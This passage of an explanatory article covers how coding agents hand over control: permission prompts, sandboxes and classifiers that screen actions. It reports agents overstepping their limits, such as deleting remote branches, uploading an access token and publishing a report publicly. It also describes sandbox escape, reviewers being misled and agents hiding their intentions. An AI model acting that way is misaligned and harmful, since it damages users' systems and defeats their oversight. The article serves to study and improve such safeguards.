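The two users' approval rates are almost the same, but the prompts save nearly 28 hours with an attentive user and waste two hours with an inattentive one. Telling these users apart requires showing them a harmful command.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts (the last two rows of the table). The decline resembles what the "cry wolf" experiments found with alarms.

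Anthropic also gave the dangerous commands to auto mode's classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. It stopped 937 of them, or 89%. In 800 of those cases the tester had approved the command, while in six other cases the tester refused a command that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

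Programmers guarding their own work might do better, since the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistaken approval would have harmed nothing they cared about. But knowing that they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual. The result is good evidence that people tire of prompts, but weaker evidence of how many dangerous commands a professional approves in a normal week.

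In March 2026, Anthropic described a log of its agents' overreach that includes deleting remote code branches, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempts to change a production database.

### When the agent asks of its own accord

Coding agents hand over control to ask for clarification as well as permission. In a summary reposted by CFA UK, a professional body for investment managers, Anthropic reports that during the hardest tasks Claude Code stops to ask for clarification at over twice the rate at which people interrupt it. It also asks more than twice as often on these tasks as on the simplest ones, which suggests that its questions are partly related to how difficult the task is.

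Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The last column below is a rough judgement about each reason and not part of the company's data.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Could it have continued alone? |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Often, if the choice is easy to reverse |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Sometimes, if it can run the test itself |
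| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Only by guessing |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | No |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Depends on the action |

An agent that asks about a vague request can save an hour of work on the wrong thing, but it saves almost nothing by asking which of two names to give a variable, because the user can change the name later. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and the data don't show how often this happens. To test whether a question was needed, developers could let copies of the agent continue without an answer and compare the results with what the user wanted, much as Waymo's engineers replay a scene without the driver.

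### Confining the agent

Engineers can reduce permission prompts by limiting what an agent can damage. In May 2026, Anthropic distinguished between supervising what an agent does and limiting what it can do. Engineers impose such limits with a sandbox, a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces on the agent's commands and any programs those commands start. The agent works inside the sandbox without asking and needs permission only to go outside it.

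A sandbox typically lets a coding agent change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved servers. Anthropic explains that each restriction depends on the other. An agent hijacked by hostile text could send out the user's secret keys if its network access were open, or alter the system and escape the sandbox if its file access were unrestricted.

A sandbox reduces L, the term in the handover rule for the loss if something goes wrong. A mistaken deletion inside a project folder may take a few minutes to repair if the programmer keeps earlier versions of the files, whereas the same deletion on a production server could take days. When L is small enough, no plausible chance of error justifies interrupting the programmer.

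Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, reports a smaller effect at Cursor, where sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The companies' users may have started with different rules, and the companies may have counted different things, since "stops" could include more than permission prompts. In OpenAI's snapshot, 92.8% of actions stayed inside the sandbox.

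Sandboxes can allow harmful actions and block harmless ones. They block harmless ones because many ordinary build and test steps need privileges that nobody expected. At first, Cursor's agents kept retrying blocked commands. The engineers changed the error messages to name the restriction responsible and, in some cases, to recommend asking for wider permission. The agents then recovered much better. Such a request is a more useful handover than a bare failure because the user learns what the agent needs and why.

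Sandboxes also let some harmful actions through. According to Anthropic's documentation, an agent with network access can still leak whatever it can read, and one with write access to a project can still damage the project's code. Neither Anthropic's 2025 post nor Haugland's gives a rate for either kind of error, so the reductions in prompts don't show how much safety the users gained or lost.

### Screening each action automatically

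The other main remedy replaces the user with a second model, a classifier that approves or refuses each doubtful action. In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March, reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. The classifier reviews other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

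The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter gives a yes or no without reasoning, and it errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model examines the same information again with careful reasoning. The second stage allows many harmless actions that the filter flagged, but also some harmful ones.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an agent that works inside a sandbox and sends a request to a separate reviewer when it needs to act outside it. If the reviewer refuses, the agent must find a safer way or ask the user.

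| Screening | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fast filter alone | 6.6% of real overreach, 1.8% of synthetic data leaks | 8.5% |
| Anthropic, both stages | 17% of real overreach, 5.7% of synthetic data leaks | 0.4% |
| OpenAI Auto-review | 9.7% of synthetic overreach | 0.9% of actions that users had approved |

Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier could also be misled by the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session. Robots that learn their limits from human answers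 have the same weakness.

OpenAI's 0.9% figure depends on treating users' approvals as correct. But users often approve without reading, so some of the refusals may have been right.

In the example with one harmful command in 1,000, screening with Anthropic's error rates would block about four harmless commands and catch the harmful one 83% of the time. Its precision would be about 17%, and the expected loss from the harmful command would fall from 40 hours to 6.8. An attentive user who catches 80% of harmful commands has an expected loss of 12.2 hours, mostly from the harmful commands they miss and the rest from time spent answering prompts. Screening has a far larger advantage over a user who has stopped reading the prompts.

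A precision of 17% is tolerable because a block usually doesn't interrupt the user. The classifier's refusal goes back to the agent, which looks for another way to do the task. Claude Code involves the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If the fast filter worked alone and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, a session would reach 20 refusals after about 235 harmless actions. The second stage lowers the rate to 0.4%, which raises that number to about 5,000, so long tasks can run without frequent handovers.

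With Auto-review, Codex stopped for human approval roughly 200 times less often than in manual mode. After the seven refusals in the snapshot, the agent found a safer way four times and asked the user three times. Anthropic's posts on auto mode give no comparable ratio, but they describe a useful handover. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude Code tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier refused, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next.

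### How far to trust the figures

All these measurements come from companies that sell the agents, and fewer interruptions make their products more attractive. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes. Some of the safety comparisons are also hard to interpret.

Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also don't show how many sessions in each mode were flagged. If auto mode produced three times as many flagged sessions per user, it could have had more harmful ones in total.

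Outside firms tested the classifier on Anthropic's behalf. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

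Trajectory Labs tested whether hostile text in web pages and other material could make an agent harm its user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the screening, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks switched off. The rate for Codex with Auto-review was 5.83%, although OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the results.

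Both companies say that screening is no guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which people or other models misled the reviewer into approving a command. They add that the reviewer can't detect harmful actions inside the sandbox, or reliably detect an agent that hides its intentions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the feature, still recommended using it in isolated environments because these can limit the damage from anything the classifier misses.

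For important changes to production systems, Anthropic recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. In March it wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. Its later finding that auto mode outperformed manual review doesn't contradict this, because that comparison was with typical users. But typical users don't become careful just because a command affects a production database. The few prompts that remain after screening are more likely to matter than those users saw before, but neither company has reported whether users read them more closely.
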